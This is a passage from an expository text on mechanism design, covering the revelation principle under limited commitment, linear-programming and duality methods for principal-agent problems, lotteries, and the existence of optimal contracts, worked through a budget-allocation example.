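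A designer who doesn't trust her knowledge of people's beliefs can look for a plan in which honesty is best whatever the others do. The revelation principle has a version for such plans, with almost the same proof, and the notes on MIT OpenCourseWare recommend it when agents may have different priors. For the sale, a fixed price of $90 is such a plan. The seller accepts it at either value, and the buyer accepts it only if she values the object at $100. Their choices don't depend on what they believe about each other, but the plan loses a worthwhile sale one time in four rather than one in twelve.

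Nash equilibrium is a strong assumption because it requires each agent to predict correctly how the others will play. Hammond (1993), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, dropped it. His agents choose a best reply to some belief about the others, and they believe that the others do the same, but their beliefs need not agree. He recovered a version of the principle by expanding an agent's type to include what the agent believes about the other agents and their behaviour. He also extended it to agents who replace the real game with a simplified model and optimise within that. The outcome then depends on these beliefs as well as on endowments and tastes, so a designer would have to ask people what they think other people think. Few real questionnaires could do this, and I read the result as showing how much Myerson's version depends on assuming equilibrium.

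Some economists prefer *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* to Nash equilibrium because it also requires sensible behaviour after events that should not occur in equilibrium. Forges and colleagues show that the strong form of the revelation principle can fail under this stricter requirement. It still holds if every combination of types has positive probability, or if only the principal's decision affects anyone's payoff. The budget example meets the first condition, since its one agent has two types and both are possible.

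Finally, the corollary assumes that the agents play the equilibrium the principal wants. Hammond complained that people often mistake incentive compatibility, a necessary condition for the desired outcome, for a guarantee of it. With one agent, the problem arises only when the agent is indifferent between options, and the principal can usually break the tie by giving up a tiny amount. But when there are several agents, a direct mechanism may have other equilibria that they all prefer to the honest one.

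### When the principal cannot bind herself

Economists have worked hardest to relax the assumption of commitment. Suppose the owner in the budget example cannot make binding promises. Once the manager has called a project good and she believes him, she would rather give him the large budget for certain than hold the lottery. A manager who foresees this will call a poor project good.

Other forms of conversation do not help her either. Suppose the manager sees his budget before he acts. If the owner thinks the project is good with probability μ, she expects 10μ − 10(1 − μ) from a large budget and 4μ + (1 − μ) from a small one, so she prefers the large budget only if μ is above 11/17, or about 65%. But the manager wants the large budget whatever the project's quality, so he would always make any statement that made her more likely to grant it. She therefore learns nothing from what he says,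 still thinks the project is good with probability 1/2, and gives him the small budget, which brings her 2.5. Her promise to hold a lottery raised this to 3.5, so the power to commit is worth at least 1 to her.

A principal can often commit to some things and not to others. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, studied this case with a single agent. They found that the principal can still use a direct mechanism in which honesty is one of the agent's best strategies. But sometimes the best arrangement has him lie with positive probability, so that she remains partly ignorant and is less tempted to exploit what he reports.

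Bester and Strausz (2003), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication*, use an example to show why the principal's ignorance can help. An agent is equally likely to be weak or able. The principal can commit to a wage for each report but not to the speed of work, y, which she sets afterwards. Work at speed y is worth 10y − y² to her if he is weak and 10y − y²/4 if he is able, and it costs him y²/5 or y²/6 respectively. Because the wage is already fixed when she sets the speed, she ignores his cost. She will make an agent she knows is weak work at speed 5 and one she knows is able work at speed 20, so an agent will sign only if the wage promised in advance covers his cost at that speed.

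| Arrangement | Speeds | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports nothing | 8 | 27.2 |
| The agent always reports honestly | 5, 20 | 26.25 |
| A weak agent lies half the time | 5, 10 | 27.5 |
| The agent reports honestly to a device that garbles some reports | 5, 13.3 | 28.7 |
| The principal can also commit to the speeds | 4.1, 12 | 40.1 |

Bester and Strausz give the payoffs of 27.5 and 28.7, and the other three follow from the same assumptions. Without commitment, complete honesty is worse for the principal than silence, partial lying is better than either, and a garbling device is better still. The device passes on an able agent's report correctly, but reports a weak agent as able about one time in five. A weak agent who randomises for himself has to be indifferent between the two results. With the device he only has to find the gamble acceptable as a whole, so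 the principal has more freedom in choosing the terms. In Bester and Strausz's solution, the weak agent gains about 1 when the device reports him correctly and loses about 4 when it doesn't, so he must be unable to walk away once the message arrives. Even the best device recovers little of what the principal loses by being unable to commit to the speed.

The device also brings the problem back within Myerson's framework. The principal becomes another player, whose uncommitted choice is a private decision and who must want to follow the recommendation she receives. Commitment now comes from the device instead of the principal. *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (2026) uses this approach for a seller who cannot promise how hard she will work with the buyer after an auction. A trustworthy mediator runs the auction and controls what the seller learns from it.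 The solution depends on the mediator being trusted by everyone, and a principal whom nobody trusts may have trouble finding such a mediator.

Bester and Strausz showed that their 2001 result does not extend to several agents, using a counterexample in which only one agent has private information. In *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, Evans and Reiche found that the result does hold in that setting if the parties can make payments to each other beforehand. It fails even with such payments when more than one agent has private information.

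The revelation principle needs a replacement when the principal and the agent deal with each other repeatedly and she can commit only to the current period's terms. Doval and Skreta (2018) provide one in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, published in *Econometrica* in 2022. The agent reports his type to a device without the principal seeing the report. The device then displays a *posterior belief*, a probability for each type the agent might have, and the current decision depends only on that belief. They prove that any equilibrium outcome of any sequence of mechanisms can also arise in this way, with an agent who always takes part and reports honestly. The displayed belief is also correct, because a principal who understood the device would reach the same belief after seeing it. In the example above, the device would display either certainty that the agent is weak or a probability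 of 35/207, about 17%, that he is weak.

The principal's problem keeps the usual constraints on honesty and participation and adds two more. The announced beliefs must average out to the prior, and the principal's choices in later periods must be optimal given her beliefs at the time. Announcing beliefs also avoids a circularity. If the device recommended future mechanisms instead, and the relationship had no last period, each mechanism would have to refer to later ones without end. Doval and Skreta apply their result to a seller with one durable good and two periods to sell it. They find that she may do better by rationing the good than by posting a price, although earlier work, which allowed fewer kinds of mechanism, had favoured posted prices. A survey from November 2026, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, still presents their theorem as the counterpart of the revelation principle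 for limited commitment over time.

Their principal still keeps to the rules of the current mechanism. The same survey describes work by Akbarpour and Li on organisers who may break even those rules if no participant can detect it. For example, a seller who promises to charge the winner of a sealed-bid auction the second-highest bid could invent a bid just below the winner's. Akbarpour and Li call a mechanism *credible* if the organiser cannot gain from such tricks. They prove that a revenue-maximising auction cannot at once be credible, take place in a single round and make honest bidding best whatever the others bid. If the seller wants a credible auction with a single round, it has to be a first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid and bidders shade their bids. To combine credibility with honest bidding, the seller has to let the price rise in the open.

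Recent papers reach different conclusions about how much commitment is worth, mostly because they study different situations. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, shows that a principal can do equally well without committing if the agent has finitely many strategies and small changes to the principal's best mechanism make only small changes to the most she can get. The owner's lottery does not meet this condition. As she raises the probability of granting a large request from 3/5 to 2/3, her expected payoff rises from 3.5 to 3.83. Just above 2/3, a manager with a poor project starts asking for the large budget and diverting it, and her payoff drops to zero. Hancart's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so this drop does not prove that commitment is valuable to the owner, though the comparison with 2.5 does. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) finds that, in its own setting,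 a principal with partial commitment can get as close as she likes to any payoff that full commitment would allow.

In both papers, everyone knows how far the principal can commit. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, asks what happens when only she knows. In his main example, a borrower offers an interest rate and an investor decides how much to lend. The borrower can then repay, or default and hand over everything she owns. The more she owns, the less tempting default is, so her promise is more believable. If the investor knew that she owned 0.75, she could credibly offer her ideal rate of 50% and would earn 0.25. If he knew that she owned only 0.3125, the highest rate she could credibly offer would be 25%, and she would earn 0.1875. Li shows that if the investor doesn't know which kind of borrower he faces, both kinds earn 0.1875, however unlikely the poorer kind may be.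 This result requires a standard restriction on what the investor may infer from an unexpected offer. Under that restriction, the richer borrower benefits from her extra wealth only if she can prove she has it before she makes the offer.

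## Finding the best mechanism by linear programming

The revelation principle lets the owner consider only mechanisms under which the manager is honest and obedient. There are still infinitely many of these, since she can grant a large budget with probability 0.6, 0.61 or any other value between 0 and 1. Myerson showed that the best one solves a linear program when there are finitely many types and decisions. People usually solve such programs by computer, but the budget example is small enough to solve by hand.

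### The program for one agent

The unknowns are the probabilities π(d₀, d | t) that define a direct mechanism, where d is now the decision recommended to the single agent. The principal chooses them to maximise

Σₜ p(t) Σ π(d₀, d | t) v(d₀, d, t)

subject to

Σ π(d₀, d | t) u(d₀, d, t) ≥ Σ π(d₀, d | r) u(d₀, δ(d), t) for every true type t, report r and rule δ,

Σ π(d₀, d | t) = 1 for every t, and π(d₀, d | t) ≥ 0 throughout.

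Sums without a subscript run over d₀ and d. The first line is the principal's expected payoff, the second is the incentive constraint from the previous section, and the third ensures that the unknowns are probabilities. The prior and the payoffs are fixed numbers that the principal knows. The problem is linear because the unknowns are only multiplied by these numbers and added together.

The budget example has three budgets, two recommendations and two types, which makes 12 unknowns. There are 14 incentive inequalities, seven for each type. One of them stops a manager with a poor project from calling it good and diverting whatever he gets:

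2π(small, apply | poor) + π(small, divert | poor) + 3π(large, divert | poor) ≥ π(small | good) + 3π(large | good).

Here π(small | good) is the total probability of a small budget after a good report, whatever the recommendation. The left side is the manager's expected payoff from honesty and obedience, and the right side is his expected payoff from the double deviation.

The right choice of unknowns can make a problem linear. In the sale example from Myerson's Nobel lecture, a plan sets a probability of sale and a price for each pair of reports, and a trader's expected gain contains the product of the two. Myerson replaced each price with an expected payment, the probability times the price, which made the expected gain linear in the unknowns.

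The same substitution gives a short proof that the mediator must cancel some sales. Suppose the plan treats the two traders alike and two eager traders always trade at $50. Let q be the probability of a sale between an eager trader and a reluctant one, and let x be the eager trader's expected gain when he meets a reluctant one. An eager trader is honest if (1/2)x + (1/2)50 ≥ (1/2)(100q − x), which simplifies to 50q − x ≤ 25. A reluctant trader refuses to trade at a loss, so x ≤ 20q. Adding the two inequalities gives 30q ≤ 25, so q is at most 5/6.

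Section 2 treated a whole schedule of payments that depend on results as one decision, which took 1,536 unknowns for each type. Prescott and Townsend (1984), in *Pareto Optima and Competitive Equilibria with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, found a method that needs fewer unknowns for an insurer who cannot see how careful a customer is. Their unknowns are the joint probabilities of an action, a result and a level of consumption. If a customer takes action a′ when the plan calls for a, the consumption attached to each result stays the same, but the probabilities of the results change. The insurer can therefore calculate what the customer would get from a′ by multiplying each joint probability by the chance of the result under a′ divided by its chance under a. That ratio is known, so the constraint that the customer must not gain by switching to a′ is linear.

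For the payment example, this method needs 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 unknowns. The ratio is undefined when a result is possible under a′ but impossible under a. Such a result proves that the agent disobeyed, so the principal can attach the lowest payment to it.

### Why a best mechanism exists

Suppose two mechanisms are incentive compatible, and the owner tosses a coin to decide which one to use. A manager who cannot gain by cheating in either mechanism cannot gain by cheating when he doesn't know which one is in use, so the mixture is also incentive compatible. A set is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members. The set of incentive-compatible mechanisms is convex because the principal may use lotteries.

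Without lotteries, the property can fail even when the principal can divide goods in any amounts. Prescott and Townsend (1984), in *General Competitive Analysis in an Economy with Private Information*, show this with two plans for people of two types. In both plans, a type 1 person is indifferent between her own bundle of goods and the type 2 bundle, but the type 2 bundle differs between the plans. If she prefers mixtures to extremes, she strictly prefers the average of the two type 2 bundles to her own bundle. She would therefore gain by lying about her type under the averaged plan, though not under either original plan.

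Convexity guarantees that if no small change to a mechanism improves it, no large change does either. A computer can therefore find the best mechanism by making small improvements until none is left. A search for the best non-random rule has no such guarantee and can be far harder, as a later section explains.

A best mechanism always exists, because a linear function always reaches its maximum on a non-empty, compact set. Forges and colleagues note that the set of incentive-compatible mechanisms is non-empty, convex and compact. With one agent, the set is non-empty because the principal can fix her decision in advance and recommend to each type the action it would take anyway. Compact means that the set is bounded, as probabilities must be, and includes its edges.

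The set includes its edges because the incentive constraints allow ties. If the owner required a manager with a poor project to strictly prefer honesty to lying, she could grant a large request with probability 0.66, 0.666 or 0.6666, doing slightly better each time, but never with probability 2/3. She would therefore have no best plan.

### Too many ways to disobey

The program has one inequality for every rule the agent might follow after a false report. An agent with two possible decisions has four such rules, but an agent with ten has 10¹⁰, or ten billion, because he can react to each of ten recommendations in ten ways. With two types, the full list would contain 40 billion inequalities.

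Almost all of them are unnecessary. A dishonest agent can decide what to do about each recommendation separately, so his best rule just collects the best reaction to each. The modeller can therefore add an unknown w(t, r, d) that caps what an agent of type t can get, after reporting r, from the cases in which the principal recommends d. Two sets of inequalities replace the rules:

w(t, r, d) ≥ Σ π(d₀, d | r) u(d₀, d′, t) for every decision d′, with the sum running over d₀, and

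Σ w(t, r, d) ≤ the payoff of type t from honesty and obedience, with the sum running over d.

If some caps satisfy both sets of inequalities, no rule lets the agent gain by lying. Conversely, if no rule lets the agent gain by lying, the modeller can satisfy both sets by setting each cap equal to the payoff from the best reaction. With ten decisions and two types, this takes 40 extra unknowns and 404 inequalities.

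The problem is easier still if the agent sees the principal's decision before he acts. The modeller can then work out the agent's best reaction to each decision from his payoffs and enter it in the program as a fixed number. Gan, Han and colleagues (2022) state the one-agent program in this form in *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems*. The program needs one inequality for each pair of a true type and a report, so the budget example needs only four.

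Doepke and Townsend (2001), in *Credit Guarantees, Moral Hazard, and the Optimality of Public Reserves*, faced the full difficulty when they studied insurance for bankers whose income and investments are both hidden. In their illustration, an agent has one of two incomes and chooses between two actions, while a planner chooses among ten transfers and ten sets of promises about the future. Before acting, the agent sees the transfer but not the promises. The table gives the size of the program for one period under three equivalent formulations.

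| Formulation | Unknowns | Constraints | Constraints with ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inequality for each rule | 200 | 2,097,174 | More than 10¹⁰⁰ |
| The agent reports his income twice | 400 | 134 | More than 10¹¹ |
| Caps on what a liar can get | 220 | 63 | 1,903 |

In the middle formulation, the agent reports again after he receives the transfer. He never lies the second time, but the planner can now specify what happens to someone who lied the first time, and the number of rules no longer depends on the number of transfers. The number of rules still grows very quickly with the number of actions, so using caps works better.

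Doepke and Townsend took the caps from earlier work by Edward S. Prescott (not the Edward C. Prescott who wrote with Townsend). In *Communication in Private-Information Models*, Prescott (2003) used a similar method for an agent who learns something about his own preferences and then chooses how to work. Prescott had also shown in 1998 that a computer can split a pure moral hazard program into smaller ones and solve those in turn. These methods help less when there are several agents, because the number of unknowns multiplies.

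### The best plan when the manager sees his budget

A manager who sees his budget applies any budget to a good project. With a poor project he applies a small budget and diverts a large one. The owner cannot change these reactions, so she only has to choose how likely each budget is after each report. Let g_S and g_L be the probabilities of a small and a large budget after a good report, and let b_S and b_L be the same after a poor report. Any remaining probability goes to no budget. She maximises

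(1/2)(4g_S + 10g_L) + (1/2)(b_S − 10b_L)

subject to

2b_S + 3b_L ≥ 2g_S + 3g_L, so that a manager with a poor project is honest, and

2g_S + 4g_L ≥ 2b_S + 4b_L, so that a manager with a good project is honest.

Suppose she always gives a small budget after a poor report. The manager with a poor project then gets 2, so whatever she offers for a good report must be worth no more than 2 to him. A large budget is worth 3 to him and brings her 10 from a good project, or 3.33 for each unit of value to him. A small budget is worth 2 to him and brings her 4, or 2 for each unit. She should therefore offer only large budgets after a good report, and grant them with probability 2/3, which makes the offer worth exactly 2 to him.

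She would lose by sometimes giving a large budget to a poor project, even though this would increase the allowance. Changing a small budget to a large one would add 1 to the allowance and let her raise the probability of a large budget for good projects by 1/3, a gain of 10/3. But the manager would divert the money, and her payoff from the poor project would fall from 1 to −10, a loss of 11.

Her best plan is to respond to a good report by giving a large budget with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise. After a poor report, she gives a small budget. A manager with a good project gets 8/3 by reporting honestly and 2 by lying, so he is honest too. The owner expects (1/2)(20/3) + (1/2)(1) = 23/6, or about 3.83.

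Without lotteries she can get at most 2.5, which is 4/3 less than she gets with the lottery. The manager prefers a larger budget to a smaller one whatever the project is like. If each report led to a certain budget and the two budgets differed, he would always make the report that led to the larger one. A plan without lotteries must therefore give every project the same budget, and a small budget is best for her.

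The gamble works because how much the manager values a large budget depends on the project. With a good project, a large budget is worth twice as much to him as a small one, so he will gamble on it if his chance of getting it is at least 1/2. With a poor project, it is worth only 1.5 times as much, so he will gamble only if his chance is above 2/3. The owner can therefore separate good projects from poor ones with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3, and picks 2/3. Prescott likewise found, in computed examples with a hidden shock and a hidden action, that lotteries over work and consumption can separate agents by what they know.

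### The best plan when he sees only the word "apply"

Now suppose the manager must choose his action before he sees the budget, and the owner tells him only that he should apply it. A manager who has falsely called his project good must then choose one action for both sizes of budget. He expects 2g_S if he applies the money and g_S + 3g_L if he diverts it. The mechanism must keep both amounts from exceeding the 2 he would get by being honest.

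Only the second limit binds. Under it, a small budget uses 1 unit of the allowance instead of 2. If the owner gives every good project a small budget, she uses 1 unit and has 1 left. Replacing a small budget with a large one uses 2 more units and brings her 6 more, so she can do it half the time. Her best plan is therefore the coin toss between a large and a small budget from section 2, and she expects (1/2)(7) + (1/2)(1) = 4.

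| Plan | After a good report | Manager with a good project | Manager with a poor project | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lottery | Small | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Lottery, budget seen | Large 2/3, none 1/3 | 2.67 | 2 | 3.83 |
| Lottery, budget concealed | Large 1/2, small 1/2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Owner knows the quality and controls spending | Large | 4 | 2 | 5.5 |

The owner gives a poor project a small budget in every plan. Concealment raises her payoff by 1/6. It also helps a manager with a good project, because he now always gets at least a small budget.

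As in section 2, hiding the budget hurts only an agent who lies, because he has to divert the money without knowing how much there is. The owner had to leave some good projects unfunded to keep him honest when he could see the budget. By hiding it, she can give those projects a small budget instead, which still keeps him honest and earns her 4.

### Proving that no other plan does better

The argument about allowances leads to the two plans but does not quite prove that they are the best. We can prove this with *duality*. Every linear program has a companion program, its dual, which gives the lowest upper bound on the original's value. We get an upper bound by multiplying each constraint by a weight of zero or more and adding the results. We did this on a small scale when we added two inequalities to prove q ≤ 5/6 for the sale.

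In the budget example, a single nonnegative multiplier is enough to bound the owner's expected payoff. Under any incentive-compatible plan, a manager with a poor project gets at least as much from honesty as from calling it good. If we add the difference, times this multiplier, to the owner's expected payoff, the total is at least as large as her payoff, so any upper bound on the total also applies to her payoff.

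The multiplier on the honesty constraint is 5/3 when the manager sees the budget and 3/2 when he doesn't. Each type has probability 1/2, so dividing by that probability gives weights of 10/3 and 3. After a poor report, the adjusted payoff is the owner's payoff plus the weight times the honest manager's payoff. After a good report, it is the owner's payoff minus the weight times what a liar with a poor project would get from the same budget. The table assumes that a manager applies every budget except a large one for a poor project. Any other recommendation gives an adjusted payoff below the best in its column.

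| Budget | Seen, good report | Seen, poor report | Concealed, good report | Concealed, poor report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | −2.67 | 7.67 | 1 | 7 |
| Large | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

For instance, a large budget after a good report brings the owner 10. A liar would divert it and get 3, so the adjusted payoff is 10 − (10/3) × 3 = 0 if the liar sees the budget and 10 − 3 × 3 = 1 if it is concealed. A small budget brings the owner 4. A liar who sees it gets 2, so the adjusted payoff is 4 − (10/3) × 2 ≈ −2.67. A liar who diverts it without seeing it gets 1, so the adjusted payoff is 4 − 3 × 1 = 1.

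A lottery over budgets gives a weighted average of the numbers in a column, so it cannot beat the largest of them. The most the owner can expect is therefore 3.83 (the average of 0 and 7.67) when the manager sees the budget, and 4 (the average of 1 and 7) when he doesn't. Her two plans reach these maximums, so no mechanism can improve on them.

We can also derive the prices from the table. If the best plan randomises between two budgets, their adjusted payoffs must be equal, or the owner would do better to drop one. When the budget is seen, she mixes a large budget with none, so 10 − 3k = 0 and k = 10/3. When it is concealed, she mixes a large budget with a small one, so 10 − 3k = 4 − k and k = 3. A manager with a good project strictly prefers to be honest, so the constraint on him does not bind and its price is zero.

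Each price measures how much the manager's temptation to lie lowers the owner's expected payoff. Suppose a manager who wants to pass off a poor project as good must forge documents, which lowers his own payoff by 0.3. The owner's allowance rises from 2 to 2.3. If the manager sees his budget, she can then grant large requests with probability 0.77 instead of 0.67, and her expected payoff rises by 0.3 × 5/3 = 0.5. If forgery lowered his payoff by 1, she would gain 5/3 and reach 5.5, the same as if she knew the project's quality and controlled the spending. When she conceals the budget, the temptation to lie lowers her payoff by less, so the price falls from 5/3 to 3/2.

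### Virtual utility

Myerson called payoffs adjusted in this way *virtual utilities*. In his terms, one type *jeopardizes* another if it is tempted to imitate the other, so that the constraint against the imitation has a positive shadow price. The jeopardized type's virtual utility is a multiple of its real utility minus a multiple of the utility the imitator would get in its place. This exaggerates the difference between the two types. In the budget example, the objective counts only the owner's payoff, so the manager's utility enters only through the shadow price. Myerson's version also covers objectives that give weight to the agents' welfare.

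He illustrated the idea with a seller whose goods may be good or bad. A good unit is worth $40 to the seller and a bad one is worth $20. A seller with bad goods is tempted to pass them off as good. At the prices that support Myerson's solution, a seller with good goods therefore behaves as if a unit were worth $50 to him, his true value of $40 plus half of the $20 difference. If a buyer would pay at most $50 for a good unit, a sale produces no virtual gain, even though it would create $10 of real value.

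In Myerson's solution, a seller with bad goods sells everything at $30 a unit, and a seller with good goods sells only a third of his stock, at $50 a unit. The seller with bad goods makes $10 a unit if he reports their quality honestly. If he claimed they were good, he would make $30 on each unit he sold but could sell only a third of them, so he would still make $10 for each unit he owns.

An outsider who knew the project's quality would consider this wasteful, along with the owner's refusal to fund one good project in three. In virtual terms, neither is wasteful. Funding a good project has a virtual payoff of 0 when the manager sees his budget, the same as not funding it. Once the shadow prices are right, the principal can treat each type separately and pick whatever has the highest virtual payoff, as though nobody could lie, because the virtual payoffs already account for the temptation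 to lie.

The best mechanism often randomizes between options with equal virtual payoffs, and the virtual payoffs alone don't determine the probabilities. Here, a large budget and no budget both have a virtual payoff of 0, which is consistent with any lottery between them. To find the probability of 2/3, the owner has to use the constraint and make the manager with a poor project exactly indifferent.

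Prices on incentive constraints also help in studying markets. Jerez (2003), in *Incentive Compatibility and Pricing under Moral Hazard*, used linear programming and duality to connect incentive constraints with the prices of insurance contracts. Most earlier work had imposed the constraints on the customers, but Jerez imposed them on the insurance firms, which don't know how careful their customers are.

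### Do people really use lotteries?

Few owners tell their managers that a coin toss will decide their budgets, so a theory in which this is optimal may seem to omit something about real contracts. Economists who use these programs have several replies of varying strength.

Prescott and Townsend argued that rationing often amounts to a lottery. In an example from their general competitive analysis, people learn privately whether they are averse to risk or indifferent to it. The following numbers fit their assumptions. Half the population gets utility 2√c from consuming c units, the other half gets c/2, and there are 5 units for each person. A planner who could see people's types would give 4 units to the risk-averse and 6 to the risk-neutral. If she can't see their types, the risk-averse will lie to get 6. She can prevent this by offering the risk-neutral a 2/3 chance of 9 units and otherwise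 nothing, which they like just as much because they still expect 6. A risk-averse person would get expected utility (2/3) × 2√9 = 4 from the gamble, the same as from 4 units for certain, so he no longer gains by lying. The lottery leaves everyone as well off as if the planner could see their types, and no plan without a lottery does as well.

The planner can randomize without tossing a coin by opening two distribution centres. One guarantees 4 units to everybody, and the other hands out 9 units to each person until it runs out. If people arrive at the second centre in random order, one in three will go home with nothing. Cutting the portion to 6 units would leave enough for everyone now in that queue, but the risk-averse would then join it too. The scheme assumes that people cannot improve their chances by coming early or strike deals with each other once they know who has been served.

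The owner can also tie the decision to an outside event unrelated to anyone's preferences, such as the exact rainfall on a given day. Kenneth Arrow pointed out to Prescott and Townsend that this has the same effect as a lottery. Economists call such events *sunspots*, and Prescott and Shell (2002), in *Introduction to Sunspots and Lotteries*, compare markets that use them with markets that trade in lotteries directly. For some general economies, including ones with moral hazard, the two produce the same allocations, provided the outside event is rich enough to supply the probabilities. For the owner's scheme to work, the manager must also be unable to predict the event when he makes his report.

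In a large population, the probability of an outcome can also be the fraction of people who get it. Prescott and Townsend's insurance model works this way, so there is no randomness in the total, and Doepke and Townsend suggest the same interpretation of their model. An owner with hundreds of managers could announce that she will fund two-thirds of all requests for large budgets. Managers can check this more easily than a private coin toss, because they can count how many requests she granted. But each manager must still be unsure whether his own request will be funded. If she funded requests in alphabetical order, the managers at the top of the list would all ask for large budgets.

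Tax offices come closest to running an open lottery when they choose some returns to audit at random. Taxpayers accept this, and nobody expects an office to collect as much if it announces its choices in advance. The owner's concealed budget also depends on keeping people uninformed.

Sometimes a fraction can replace a probability. Myerson's seller of high-quality goods sells a third of his stock for certain, which is worth the same to him as a one-in-three chance of selling all of it. This requires divisible goods and people who care only about averages. The owner can't do this, because two-thirds of a large budget might not be enough to carry out two-thirds of the project.

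The best reason to doubt that the owner would use a lottery is that she might be able to pay the manager a bonus instead. Suppose the bonus is worth as much to him as it costs her. Each unit she promises for reporting a poor project costs her 1/2 on average, since half of all projects are poor, and relaxes a constraint whose multiplier is 5/3, so she should pay. With a bonus of 1, a manager with a poor project gets 3 for being honest, as much as he could get by lying and diverting a large budget. The owner can then give every good project a large budget and every poor one a small budget, without a lottery. Her expected payoff is (1/2)(10) + (1/2)(1 − 1) = 5, more than the 4 she could get from a lottery with a concealed budget. If she cannot fine the manager, no plan does better, because a multiplier of 1/2 on the same constraint gives an upper bound of 5.

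## Wages and other choices with infinitely many values

If an owner can pay her manager a bonus of any amount from zero upwards, Myerson's program needs infinitely many unknowns, because it has one for each decision the principal might take. She could instead make the amount itself an unknown, but the program would then be nonlinear. If she pays a bonus b with probability q, the manager's expected gain contains the product of q and b. If he is risk-averse, it also contains a curved function of b, which would make the program nonlinear even if q were fixed.

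### A grid of payments

Prescott and Townsend met this problem in a model of insurance where customers know whether their own risk is high or low. A policy sets a customer's consumption at c₀ after a loss and c₁ otherwise. A customer who suffers a loss with probability θ expects utility θU(c₀) + (1 − θ)U(c₁), and each type must prefer its own policy to the other's. Because U is curved, the pairs of policies that satisfy this condition do not form a convex set. Prescott and Townsend therefore allowed only n levels of consumption and let the insurer choose one lottery over them for customers who suffer a loss and another for those who don't. U(c) is then a known number at each level, the unknowns are 2n probabilities for each type, and every constraint is linear.

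The grid can be quite fine. In the earlier example with three actions and results worth 0, 1 and 7, payments from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01 give 701 possible payments for each result and more than 344 million schedules. That is far too many to treat each schedule as a separate decision, but Prescott and Townsend's method for hidden actions needs only 6,309 unknowns.

Lotteries also fill the gaps in the grid. If the best payment is 3 and the grid offers only 2 and 4, a risk-neutral agent is just as happy with a coin toss between them, which costs the principal the same on average. If the agent is risk-averse, the gap raises the principal's average cost. Suppose his utility from a payment c is √c and she has promised him an expected utility of 2. She could pay 4 for certain, but if the grid offers only 1 and 9, she has to toss a coin between them, at an average cost of 5. With 2.25 and 6.25 on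 the grid, the average cost falls to 4.25. A lottery between neighbouring payments in a computed solution may therefore mean only that the best payment lies between them.

### Credit in Thai villages and towns

A linear program with lotteries gives probabilities as its solution, which makes it easy to compare with data. Karaivanov and Townsend (2014), in *Dynamic Financial Constraints*, used this to ask what kind of credit and insurance is available to Thai households that run small businesses. They considered six possibilities:

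- no access to finance
- saving only
- borrowing and lending
- insurance from someone who cannot see the household's effort (moral hazard)
- insurance that the household can walk away from (limited commitment)
- full insurance

They wrote each model as a linear program over many periods, with values limited to a grid. Each program's solution gives the probability of every combination of consumption, business assets, investment and income. They then chose the parameters that made the survey data most probable, allowing for measurement error, and tested the models against each other in pairs.

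| Data used | Best fit, rural households | Best fit, urban households |
|---|---|---|
| Assets, investment and income | Saving only, or borrowing and lending | Saving only |
| Consumption and income | Moral hazard, sometimes tied with others | Moral hazard or full insurance |
| All of these | Saving only, or borrowing and lending | Moral hazard |

The bottom row is the most reliable. When Karaivanov and Townsend generated artificial data from the moral hazard model and added large measurement errors, they could rule out only the model without finance using data on assets, investment and income. Adding consumption data made the models much easier to tell apart. Incentive constraints of Myerson's kind therefore seem to describe urban credit better than the alternatives they tried, but not rural credit. Changing the grid size did not alter their conclusions.

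The grid also let them avoid a common shortcut. Economists often replace all the constraints on an agent's effort with the single condition that a small change in effort would not benefit him. This *first-order approach*, which James Mirrlees introduced, can fail when a large change would benefit him. Kadan and colleagues call even the best known conditions for using it highly restrictive. A program on a grid compares every level of effort with every other, so it does not need those conditions.

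### When a best mechanism exists

A program on a finite grid always has a best solution, but there may be none when payments can take any value. Mirrlees found this in a standard model in which the agent has logarithmic utility and his output is his effort plus normally distributed noise. Extremely low output is far more likely if he has shirked, so the principal can pay him an almost fixed wage and punish him severely if output falls below a very low threshold. She can get as close as she likes to what she would earn if she could see his effort by lowering the threshold and making the punishment harsher, but no contract earns her that full amount.

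Economists had dealt with this by restricting the contracts. Holmström, for example, set upper and lower bounds on pay and limited how much it could vary with results. As Kadan and colleagues point out, a contract that breaks such restrictions might be better for the principal. They proved instead that a best mechanism exists among all mechanisms, for one agent with both a hidden type and a hidden action, if three main conditions hold:

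1. The agent's utility has a floor, and the principal's expected gain has a ceiling. The floor rules out Mirrlees's example.
2. If rewards can raise the agent's utility without limit, their cost to the principal rises faster, so that the utility he gets per unit of cost tends to zero. Utility of √c satisfies this, but a risk-neutral agent with no cap on his pay does not.
3. Either the same results are possible whatever the agent's type and action, or each result has a worst reward that is the same for all types and actions.

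The theorem also needs some technical conditions, mostly about continuity, and at least one incentive-compatible mechanism with a finite expected loss. The set of types can be infinite. In the 2017 published version, Kadan and colleagues extended the result to a principal who, like Myerson's, makes decisions besides choosing the agent's contract.

The proof starts with a sequence of mechanisms whose payoffs approach the best possible. The next step is to find a limit that is itself a mechanism, but without lotteries there may be none. Kadan and colleagues give the example of a bidder who bids 0 if the nth decimal place of his value is even and 1 if it is odd. As n increases, his bid at a given value keeps switching between 0 and 1. But his behaviour looks more and more like a coin toss that doesn't depend on his value, and this coin toss is the limit if strategies can be random. For the same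 reason, they describe a contract by the joint distribution of results and rewards that it produces. Since the principal's expected losses are bounded along the sequence, very expensive rewards must be rare. This guarantees that some subsequence of the distributions converges, and its limit gives a lottery over rewards for each result.

It remains to show that this limit still gives the agent a reason to obey. Suppose the nth contract pays n with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing. Each contract costs 1 on average, but in the limit the prize disappears and the cost drops to zero, which is better for the principal. An agent with utility √c gets expected utility √n/n from the nth contract, which is 0.1 when n is 100 and 0.01 when n is 10,000. This tends to zero, so he loses nothing in the limit either. A risk-neutral agent expects 1 from every contract but nothing from the limit, so he may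 stop obeying. The second condition excludes this case.

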